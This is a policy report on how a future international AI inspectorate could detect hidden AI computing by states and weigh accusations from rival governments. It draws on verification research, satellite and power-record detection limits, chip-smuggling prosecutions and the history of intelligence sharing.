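# Tips from rival states to an AI inspectorate: who can detect hidden AI computing, and when an accusation should be believed

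## What an AI inspectorate is and why it would receive tips

An AI inspectorate is an international or two-party body that checks whether states keep an agreement on artificial intelligence. None exists yet. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts their material to weapons. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the agency combines information that governments share with visits by its own inspectors. An AI inspectorate would probably do the same, and some of the information it received would be tips, which are claims by one state that another has broken the agreement. The state that makes the claim is the accuser, and the other is the accused.

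The inspectorate's job is verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as giving one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Punishing violators is a separate job. The IAEA, for example, mostly reports apparent breaches to the UN Security Council and leaves the response to governments, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes.

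### Why the agreements count chips

The agreements concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A developer trains such a system by running thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months to adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. Ideally, a treaty would restrict what the finished system can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would prefer this too, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a new system will be able to do. The full draft treaty in their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore limits the amount of computation used in training instead.

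Other inputs would be harder to police. Baker and colleagues observe that electricity has too many other uses, and that algorithms and data are easy to hide because they take up so little physical space. AI chips, by contrast, are specialised, and a frontier developer needs them in large numbers. Very few firms can make them, or make the machines that make them. One Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and each machine travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. ASML is a chokepoint, meaning a firm or state that sells something chipmakers need and few others sell.

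Drafters express the limit as a number of elementary arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, four of which cap training at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Chip capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a data-center chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts.

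Dividing a ceiling by the speed of a cluster (a set of chips wired to work together) gives the time a violator would need to reach that ceiling. The figures below assume that every chip runs at its full rated speed. Chips run well below that speed in real training, so the true times would be longer.

| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
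| 16 H100-equivalents | about 2 years | about 2,000 years |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | about 28 hours | about 3 years |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | about 3 hours | about 4 months |

How fast an inspectorate must act therefore depends on the ceiling. Under the highest ceiling, a violator must run a very large cluster for months, which gives evidence time to accumulate. Under the lowest, 10,000 hidden chips could finish a forbidden run within days, before a committee could meet to discuss it. This is one reason Scher and colleagues, who propose the lowest ceiling, would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Hidden chips above that limit would already be a breach, so inspectors would not have to catch the run in progress.

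Computing power remains a proxy for danger. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI verification, defends using it in the near term because a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and so leaves evidence before the system is complete. He also explains why it will become less reliable. More efficient algorithms get more capability from a run that stays under the threshold, and some newer systems gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without a new training run.

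### Declarations and the ways around them

The inspectorate would start from declarations, which are reports in which a state, or a company under its laws, tells the inspectorate what AI chips it owns and what it is doing with them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a demanding example. It would require a state to report any training run above 10^22 operations before the run begins, provide an estimate of the run's total computation, and give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to the training code and data.

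Checking a declaration means checking that it is correct and that it is complete. Baker and colleagues break this down into the routes that a cheat might take:

- describe a declared run falsely;
- describe a run truthfully and hope that nobody notices it breaks a rule;
- carry out an extra, unreported run on a cluster that the inspectorate knows about;
- carry out the run on a cluster that the inspectorate does not know about.

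A sensible cheat would pick whichever route carries the smallest chance of discovery, so a regime is about as strong as its weakest check.

For the first three routes, the inspectorate knows where the chips are, so it can check the operator's claims on site. It can compare a declared run with the data center's own logs, measure the machines' power use to see whether it matches the reported computation, and rerun part of the declared work to see whether it gets the same result. Many of these techniques are immature, and Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around the ones that rely on chips and sensors until research advances, but inspectors would at least know which site to examine.

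The fourth route is covert compute, meaning chips or data centers that a state should have declared but has not. Inspectors have no building to visit and no logs, meters or cameras to check, so they have only outside evidence: satellite images, shipping records, an employee who talks, or a tip. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting covert compute is the part of verification most likely to fail, and that without it a regime "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". They think satellites can reliably spot a data center above about 10 megawatts when nobody is trying to hide it, but are much less sure when somebody is.

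Hiding an AI cluster does not require an unusual site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed and finds it feasible only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. Repairs would be far easier in a mine or excavated cavity, and easier still in an ordinary industrial building, where equipment arrives in ordinary shipments and staff can come and go without attracting attention. Once running, such a building may be easier to find than a seabed cluster, but its construction reveals much less.

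The same worry appears in proposals that involve no treaty. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing between research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland notes that a cheat could try to get around almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on computing that nobody effectively monitors.

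### A reference case

This report uses a simple agreement described by Daley as its reference case. The United States and China each promise to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. A run above that threshold is a breach unless its owner has declared it and the monitors can watch it. National law requires laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. The inspectorate, a jointly governed secretariat, receives narrow reports drawn from those records and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggests a breach, it asks for managed access, which is a visit under rules that protect unrelated secrets.

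The agreement gives each side warning but does not stop either from building more powerful systems. Warning is useful only to states that fear surprise more than they value secrecy, and Daley acknowledges that he assumes both sides do. A state that expected a short lead to become permanent would have little reason to sign. Daley also says that he limits the agreement to two parties for clarity, and that a working regime would need the cooperation of other countries that host chips.

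Suppose one power has listed forty data centers, and the other tells the secretariat that there is a forty-first inside what looks like a refrigerated warehouse, where 20,000 H100-equivalents are training a system above the threshold. The secretariat finds no such site in its inventory, but that would be the case whether the tip was true or the building was an ordinary refrigerated warehouse. The tip makes several claims (that the site holds a data center, that the chips are there, and that the run is above the threshold), and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. A photograph of heavy cooling equipment would support the first claim but provide little evidence for the last.

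### What an accuser can know, and why it may not be believed

A state that made such a charge could have learned of the warehouse in several ways. One is through national technical means, a Cold War term for a state's own remote collection, such as satellites and signals interception, when used to check a treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts that Soviet objections to on-site inspections had blocked arms control agreements, and that when the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements in the early 1970s, each relied on its own satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to whistleblowers, customs data and financial records, because a state can also use those without the suspect's permission. The narrower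 meaning is more useful for judging tips, since a photograph and an informant can be wrong for different reasons.

Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications or networks, such as messages between the warehouse and a server supplier. Human intelligence comes from people, such as a technician who installed the racks. Supply-chain intelligence comes from the making, sale, shipping and servicing of chips and chip-making machines, and might include a distributor's record of selling 2,500 eight-chip servers to a company with no known business. The accuser may hold all of these and pass on only a one-line conclusion, because revealing how it knows could make it lose the source.

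Finding covert compute takes satellites, intercepts, informants and access to the chip trade. Few states have these on a large scale, and those with the most reason to use them to watch a frontier AI power are its competitors. The inspectorate would therefore depend on tips from a violator's rivals, which are usually the best-informed sources but may gain from a false charge.

An accuser might gain access to a rival's sensitive sites. Daley explains that a monitor who checks whether a run stayed under the threshold could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work. An accuser that provoked a visit to an innocent but sensitive site might learn some of this, particularly if its own nationals were among the inspectors. In early 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to police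 a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. Agreement was difficult partly because inspectors could use each visit to spy as well as to verify compliance. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspecting.

Accusations can also undermine the agreement itself. During the test-ban debates, opponents of a ban cited a real technique, muffling an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and argued from the most generous assumptions about how well it would work. Daley expects the same kind of dispute over compute thresholds. A government that wanted to escape its obligations could justify doing so with an allegation that nobody could disprove.

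An accuser may also be wrong. The inspectorate can receive the same sentence from a state that is mistaken, a state that is lying, and a state that is telling the truth but has removed its sources. Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence as one of six possible layers of verification and list among its drawbacks that it is more adversarial and "harder for third parties to verify". The remedy is corroboration, meaning support from a source that does not depend on the accuser. Two satellite images from the same government do not corroborate each other in this sense, however sharp they are.

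The most direct way to check an accusation is a challenge inspection, a visit to the suspected site made at short notice after someone alleges a violation. Scher and colleagues include these inspections in their draft and model them on the Chemical Weapons Convention. An executive council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would approve them, and the council's proactive decisions need consensus. If approving an inspection counts as a proactive decision, an accused council member could block an inspection of its own site.

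### No such body exists

No AI inspectorate exists. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on "super intelligence", but the dialogue has no inspectors. President Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. Even after a founding treaty, agreeing on inspections would take time, since the IAEA took thirteen years to reach its model agreement on them. Any account of how an AI inspectorate would handle tips therefore has to draw on verification research, the record of the chip trade, formal models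 of persuasion and the history of earlier accusations.

The designers of an AI inspectorate have to estimate how much hidden computing it would find without help, and what the United States and China could each tell it about the other. The inspectorate needs its own analysts and data, access to supply records held in the Netherlands, Taiwan and other supply-chain chokepoints, and a way to rate accusers by their past claims. Its designers also have to decide how much weight it should give a rival's accusation and how it should test one, both when the accusation concerns a building that inspectors can visit and when it concerns an activity that may leave no visible trace. They need a procedure for handling a tip from arrival to finding and a response to the complaint that the inspectorate works for Western intelligence, and they have to choose between a two-party and a many-party body.

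## How much hidden computing an inspectorate could find without state intelligence

An inspectorate without state intelligence could still buy satellite images, read planning documents and ask electricity companies for their records. How much hidden computing it found would depend mainly on the size of the sites. The methods that independent researchers have tried in public can find sites down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the owner is not trying to hide them.

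In the fullest public analysis, Koopmanschap and Barten divide the policing of AI chips into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing every new chip under monitoring as it leaves the factory, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They then assess how well an inspectorate could still do each task as the computing needed for a violation shrinks.

The first two would still work fairly well. Inspectors would monitor declared chips one by one, so it matters little whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 1,000, and if monitoring fails they can cut the power to the whole site. New chips come from very few suppliers, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If the threshold fell far enough, a secret chip factory might become feasible,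 but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it would still be bigger and easier to spot than the data centers an inspectorate would have to find at the same threshold.

Undeclared chips are harder to find at smaller sites, because the signs that give a site away are weaker and more ordinary buildings resemble it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the other two tasks do.

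If controls on new chips work from the first day of the agreement, nobody can add to a hidden stock later, and inspectors need to search only for chips that already existed. The inspectorate would then need outside intelligence most in its first years, when it had the least experience and no record by which to judge an accuser.

### What each method shows at four sizes

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to remove. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations in satellite images of suspected AI data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cooling equipment as the feature that best separates a data center from other buildings, so most of their limits depend on the kind of cooling a site of a given size would use.

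A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. At that scale operators use arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are not economic for loads much below 5 to 10 megawatts. The chips themselves would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. (These are American figures, and an inspector would want the same numbers for Chinese buildings before relying on them.)

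A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These are long metal boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too. An installation with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Aircraft can photograph buildings in finer detail than satellites, and from the side, which settles some doubtful cases. The photographs still show only the outside, and the aircraft need permission to fly over.

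An investigator using power records looks for a customer whose demand is high and hardly changes between day and night. Data centers fit that description, but so do smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or about 75 megawatts each on average. An electricity company can easily notice a constant load of 10 megawatts, but it cannot tell from the load what the customer is doing.

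| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | Satellites | Aircraft | Power records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Reliable | Reliable where overflight is possible | Load stands out, but some cryptocurrency mines draw more |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Reliable down to about this size | Reliable where overflight is possible | Load is visible, but many factories and mines look the same |
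| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Poor, because the cooling resembles a hotel's or a hospital's | A closer view of the same ambiguous equipment | Load resembles that of a large hospital or cold store |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | No distinctive feature | No distinctive feature | Lost among millions of mid-size customers |

All the entries in this table assume that nobody is hiding the site.

The satellite limit comes from a test by Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 published a classifier that judges whether a building is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the only four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Because the sample contained none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range.

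Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis of open sources. They acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have abilities the open literature does not reflect, so the figure is a poor guide to what the United States or China can detect. It is a better guide to what an inspectorate could detect alone, since an inspectorate would start with much the same images and software.

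### What the limits mean for a training ceiling

Missing sites below 10,000 H100-equivalents matters more if the agreement sets a low ceiling on operations per run. Under a ceiling of 10^27 operations, a site just small enough to avoid detection by satellite would need about three years for one forbidden run, which an inspectorate could probably tolerate. Under a ceiling of 10^24, 1,000 H100-equivalents would finish a forbidden run in about 12 days and 100 would finish in about four months. None of the three methods can reliably find sites of either size.

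Koopmanschap and Barten expect that negotiators would have to lower the ceiling over time, as algorithms improve, to keep the same capabilities out of reach. They also expect a given amount of computing to fit into smaller sites, because chips are improving and developers are learning to train systems across several locations. An inspectorate that could police an agreement alone in its first year might be unable to do so a few years later.

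Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that when owners deliberately hide their computing, nobody can rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also say that how much concealment can achieve is very uncertain and needs more study.

Combining methods could help, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of electricity. If satellites missed three sites in ten and power records independently missed three in ten, the two together would miss about one in eleven. But a capable state hiding a site would plan for both checks, so a site that escaped one would be more likely to escape the other. Combining methods would therefore help least against the states an inspectorate has most reason to worry about.

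The methods also differ in the permission they require. Photographing a country from orbit requires none. Aircraft need access to its airspace, and power records need the cooperation of its utilities, which in a serious case means that of the accused state. Instruments that pick up vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions could help with an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so Koopmanschap and Barten class them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search.

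### Recognising a site and finding one

Clymer's test measured whether the program can tell that a given building is a data center. An inspectorate looking for covert compute has to search a whole country, so false alarms matter as much as misses. Koopmanschap and Barten give no figure for how often the program mistakes an ordinary building for a data center. If it did so once in every thousand buildings, and a country had 500,000 buildings worth checking, inspectors would have to clear 500 ordinary buildings to find one hidden data center. Clearing each would take further evidence or a visit.

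The closest thing to a real search is Epoch AI's public map of large AI data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the map covers sites that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites, so a better-funded team with a wider remit would find more. But most owners of the mapped sites were not hiding them, and some had announced them.

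Much of the work of finding data centers is reading documents. If published images do not show a site, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search for records, such as permit applications, that often give a more precise address. Satellite images then show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the institute as admitting that some data centers will be so obscure that no news, rumor or database mentions them. It says that larger sites are more likely to attract reports, but that the many sites below 100 megawatts "could add up to significant levels of AI compute".

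That is ten times the size at which Clymer's program begins to work. So an inspectorate without state help might miss many sites that its software would recognise at once if somebody pointed to them. The most useful thing a tip can supply is therefore a location. Even an address without evidence would reduce a search of the whole country to the examination of one building.

Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much. If the tip about the refrigerated warehouse was true, the site would draw about 20 megawatts, enough for satellites to identify it unless its owner had disguised it. But a refrigerated warehouse also has cooling equipment and a steady demand for electricity, so its power records would not settle whether the tip was true.

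### How the proposals fill the gap

Most drafters of AI agreements assume that states will search for hidden computing. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, member states' intelligence and domestic law-enforcement agencies work together to locate existing chips, using supply records, open sources, power monitoring, whistleblowers, challenge inspections and their own secret intelligence collection. The draft also supports independent verification by the United States and China. Its technical body coordinates the checking, but most of the information it would need about hidden chips would come from governments with their own reasons for sharing it.

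*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) looks at a harder version of the problem, an agreement that also bans some kinds of research. It lists eight ways to detect or prevent covert projects, in rough order of priority. Whistleblowers come first, followed by intelligence gathering on known suspects and intelligence gathering to identify unknown ones. Interviews with researchers and international search warrants come next, but inspectors must already know whom to question or where to look. Of the methods near the top of the list, only whistleblowers could give an inspectorate its first lead without going through a state.

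Scher also thinks that AI research is harder to detect than the secret weapons programs of the past, because its only inputs with a notable physical presence are chips and data centers, and a project needs relatively few of them. He cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind the AI systems Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing. He calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world. He is more hopeful about detecting research that needs large-scale testing, since bigger experiments are easier to notice. An inspectorate that policed research would have to look for clusters as small as eight chips and would depend almost entirely on informants, but the reference agreement covers only large training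 runs.

State intelligence would not find everything either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly locate and audit the world's AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most of the chips sit in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and the chip companies' customer records would lead to the rest. The blog's author helped with some of the scenario's writing, so this is a sympathetic account. The gap between this estimate and Epoch AI's 15% doesn't measure the value of government access, because the 98.5% is a forecast of how many chips governments could trace, while the 15% counts chips at sites that researchers have actually mapped.

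The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, and both governments performed competently, China could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% confidence interval) when the agreement began "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". A reader quotes this estimate from one of the scenario's supplements in the comments under *Additional research for Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026). The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it is still substantially uncertain.

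The word "unambiguous" matters here because an American agency might well hold ambiguous evidence of such a diversion, such as a shipment that never arrived or an intercepted remark. Washington would be inclined to send this kind of evidence to an inspectorate. Tips about covert compute may therefore often be weak even when they are true, because a government with overwhelming proof would have less need of an inspectorate's judgment.

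### When states share what they know

States do not always share what their intelligence services find. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue, in the case of nuclear weapons, that a government that learns of a violation often wants to expose it but holds back because publication could reveal how it found out. An international body can ease this problem if it can receive the information, act on it and keep it secret.

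Carnegie and Carson tested the argument on the IAEA. The agency began using intelligence from member states more widely in the early 1990s, after the discovery of a secret Iraqi weapons program that its inspections had missed. Carnegie and Carson gathered new data on the intelligence that states had disclosed to the agency and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that once the agency got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

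The result is plausible, but it rests on the history of one agency. The Cold War ended in the same years, and the shock of Iraq would have made governments more willing to share intelligence regardless of how the agency handled secrets. The data can also include only those secret disclosures that later came to light. The finding supports building strong protection for secrets into an AI inspectorate from the start, but it is little help in estimating how much more intelligence the inspectorate would receive as a result.

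This kind of protection would be harder to provide in a body run by two rivals. Scher describes the technical body in the draft treaty as staffed by representatives of certain signatory countries. If half the analysts were Chinese officials, Washington would have to assume that Beijing would soon read any American tip about a Chinese site, so it would probably send only its conclusion without the evidence, or nothing.

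Secrecy also gives the states that supply intelligence a subtle form of influence over the body that relies on it, as Carnegie and Carson point out. Those states choose which suspicions to pass on, and outsiders cannot examine the evidence. With so few possible suppliers, an AI inspectorate's agenda could come to reflect the priorities of one or two governments. The accused would then have some grounds for complaint even if every tip was accurate.

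In an earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson explain why a state may keep quiet about a violation even when its sources are safe. If the violation becomes public, other governments may conclude that cheating is common, or feel threatened enough to break the rules themselves, so a state that values the agreement may prefer to deal with the violator in private. A state with its own undeclared AI data center could also keep quiet to avoid starting a round of inspections.

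A lack of tips is therefore weak evidence of compliance. Suppose that one side runs a covert site in ten of the 100 years of an agreement, that the other side's intelligence services discover half of these sites, and that their government reports half of what they discover. The inspectorate would receive a true tip in two or three of the ten years. If nobody made false charges, it would receive no tips in the other 97 or 98 years, and seven or eight of those would contain a violation. A year without tips would lower the chance of a covert site only from 10% to slightly under 8%.

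## What the United States and China can each see of the other's AI

Most tips about covert compute would probably come from the United States and China, so the inspectorate's analysts would need to know roughly what each government could plausibly have learned about the other. The United States has a long lead in spy satellites, close allies in Asia and Europe, and the companies that design most of the world's AI chips, so many people assume that it sees more. The public record supports that assumption for some kinds of information and undermines it for others.

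Public cases are an uneven guide to Chinese and American espionage, because the two countries publish different things. American prosecutors charge smugglers and spies in open court, and reporters read the files. China usually tries espionage cases in secret, so most of what outsiders know about American spying there comes from leaks, press reports and Chinese accusations. A count of public cases would show a great deal of Chinese espionage and very little American, partly because of how the two legal systems work.

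### Satellites

Both countries can photograph any building in the other. In August 2019 President Trump posted a picture of a damaged Iranian launch pad, and independent analysts judged that an American spy satellite had taken it and that it showed details as small as about 10 centimeters. China keeps the quality of its military satellites secret, but a Chinese company, Chang Guang Satellite Technology, runs a commercial fleet of more than 100 satellites called Jilin-1, the sharpest of which show details as small as roughly half a meter. In 2025 the US State Department accused the company of supplying pictures to Houthi forces in Yemen, which the company denied.

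Images with half-meter resolution can show a row of cooling towers, but estimating how much computing a building holds takes sharper ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts count and measure the fans on each cooling unit to estimate how much electricity the building's machines use. They prefer images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or finer for this. They think about 80% of their power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

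Chinese analysts can study American sites without Chinese satellites because companies sell detailed aerial photographs of those sites. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to tell whether a data center is running. China tightly restricts aerial surveys by foreigners, so the United States needs its secret satellites to get comparable images of Chinese sites.

Building design also affects what each country can see. Chinese operators often put a roof over the electrical substation, which usually stands in the open in the United States. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

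Open sources can still reveal a good deal about a Chinese site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) covers a complex in Inner Mongolia whose AI chips belong to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. Epoch AI used seven high-resolution satellite images and some public documents to work out when each building started up. It looked for water vapor above the cooling towers, parked cars, and colored fringes around the fans, which appear when the blades are spinning because the satellite records one color after another. It estimated that in August 2026 the site held about 81,000 H100-equivalents and could draw 170 megawatts.

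That is about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, roughly twice the figure for Nvidia's H100, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. A 10-megawatt site, about the smallest that Clymer's program reliably recognised, would hold 10,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips but fewer than 5,000 of Huawei's. A secret Chinese project would therefore be easier to hide from satellites if it used smuggled American chips.

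### Planning documents and company records

The two countries differ most in what ordinary paperwork reveals. A data center in the United States needs permits from local authorities, many of which publish them online. Most sites need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute, and the permit gives the number of generators and the power of each. Applications often include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Epoch AI has also found useful details in a tax agreement, a grid operator's announcements and Elon Musk's posts.

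Beijing can read Epoch AI's map of AI data centers at no risk, and most of the sites on it are American. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described a list of 13 large American sites. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the map covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. The December figure was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten quoted was a count of chips from an older edition.

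Outsiders can learn a fair amount about China's data centers from public announcements. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* added up the announced investments in the country's planned data center hubs and found that they already came to almost 75% of the 400 billion renminbi (about $55 billion) that planners expected. At Horinger, a local government announced in September 2026 that a building had passed its completion filing, and Epoch AI used the date to predict when the building would open. Local officials have reason to publicise projects that bring in investment, but they would have no reason to publicise a secret one.

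Other Chinese records have become harder to reach. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law, and police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies. An American analyst may therefore need a secret source to find out who owns a warehouse in Inner Mongolia, while a Chinese analyst looking up the owner of a warehouse in Texas could often start with a county website.

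### Chips and payments

The United States learns most about China's AI from the chip trade, because American companies design the most powerful AI chips and American law restricts their sale to China. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the company that owns them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace most of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal which building it is in.

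Smuggling cases show how Washington follows individual shipments. In October 2026 Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty to charges including conspiring to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors had described a scheme to send about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a California court sentenced a man to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips.

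Other cases remain allegations. A co-founder of Super Micro, whom prosecutors charged alongside Sun, pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. In the month of Sun's plea, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million.

The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the evidence against Lui. Prosecutors cite a purchase order for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million, and a packing list showing the servers leaving Los Angeles for Kuala Lumpur. They also cite an email in which an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China. If each server held the usual eight chips, the order was for 216 H100s, which would draw about 0.2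 megawatts, too little for any satellite to detect. At the same price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s, so even all the allegedly smuggled hardware in one building would be slightly too small to detect with the satellite methods that independent researchers have tested.

The reported evidence traces the servers from the United States through Malaysia, but it does not identify the Chinese building where they ended up. Prosecutors say Lui shipped the servers in 2023 and 2024, but they did not charge him until the autumn of 2026. By then, 8,500 H100s could have finished a run of 10^24 operations hundreds of times. Investigators often know about a scheme long before prosecutors can prove it, so a tip to an inspectorate could come much sooner.

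The Super Micro case suggests that on-site inspections can be fooled. According to the indictment, Sun helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to a US Commerce Department officer, who saw the dummies instead of the real servers, which were already in China. Investigators had uncovered the deception by March 2026, when prosecutors brought the charges.

American agencies have also hidden location trackers in some shipments, according to a Reuters report carried in Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Two unnamed people with direct knowledge told Reuters about the practice, and five more in the server trade said they knew of it. People in the trade described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Dell said it knew of no such government program,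 and Nvidia said it does not install secret trackers in its products. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) notes that American law enforcement has used location trackers for decades, though their use on chips is fairly new.

A tracker could in principle reveal the address of the building, which the court papers lack. But it works only on shipments that investigators already suspect, and another person told Reuters they had seen images of resellers removing trackers from servers. Reuters could not establish how often the agencies use trackers.

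Payments also leave a trail. Prosecutors say that Lui's company received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping firms based in Malaysia. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* describes a separate case from November 2025, in which four people allegedly used a front company called Janford Realtor and sellers received wire transfers from China. Washington can follow money that passes through American or cooperative foreign banks. It would have a much harder time tracing a renminbi payment between two Chinese companies, which is how a covert project using Chinese chips would probably pay.

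China has no comparable position in the American chip supply. It can read the capital spending that listed American companies report each quarter, but those totals are so large that a hidden site would not stand out. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so a 20-megawatt site would cost around $760 million. The largest American technology companies each spend many times that every quarter.

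### Intercepts and network access

The best-documented American break-in at a Chinese technology company is more than ten years old. In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had entered the servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen and copied internal emails and the source code of Huawei products. It did so partly to find out whether the company worked with the Chinese military. In 2023 China's Ministry of State Security publicly accused the agency of having had access to the servers since 2009.

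Huawei is now China's leading designer of AI chips, so with the same access today Washington could learn how many chips the company makes and who receives them. Nothing public indicates whether the agency still has that access, and Huawei has had years to rebuild its defenses. The case is good evidence that American agencies will try to spy on a company like Huawei, but we can infer little from it about what they can read in 2026.

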